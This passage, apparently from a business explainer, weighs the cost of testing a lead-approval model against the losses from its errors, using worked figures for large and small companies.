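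But a company should compare the cost of a test with the total cost of acting on the model's verdicts, since the model may repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. In the earlier example, the lenient model approved 70% of non-buyers and lost $165,000 on 1,000 leads, while the profitable one approved 40%. A company can tell these two models apart about 95% of the time by testing on 30 past leads that didn't buy and treating a model that approves at least 17 of them as the lenient one. A salesperson could probably prepare these leads in a day or two, though they may not be entirely typical if the company chose to pursue them.

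Suppose the test costs $1,000 and there is a 10% chance that the company has picked the lenient model. Avoiding the $165,000 loss is worth about $16,500 on average. If the model fails the test, the company should try another 30 leads before dropping it, because mistakenly dropping the profitable model would also be expensive.

A company with only 50 leads a year would lose about $8,250 by using the same lenient model, and a 10% chance of avoiding that loss is worth $825. The $1,000 test wouldn't pay for itself in the first year, though it might over two years. Until the company has better evidence, it can use the model to draft questions or flag possible problems, while a person reads all 50 leads.
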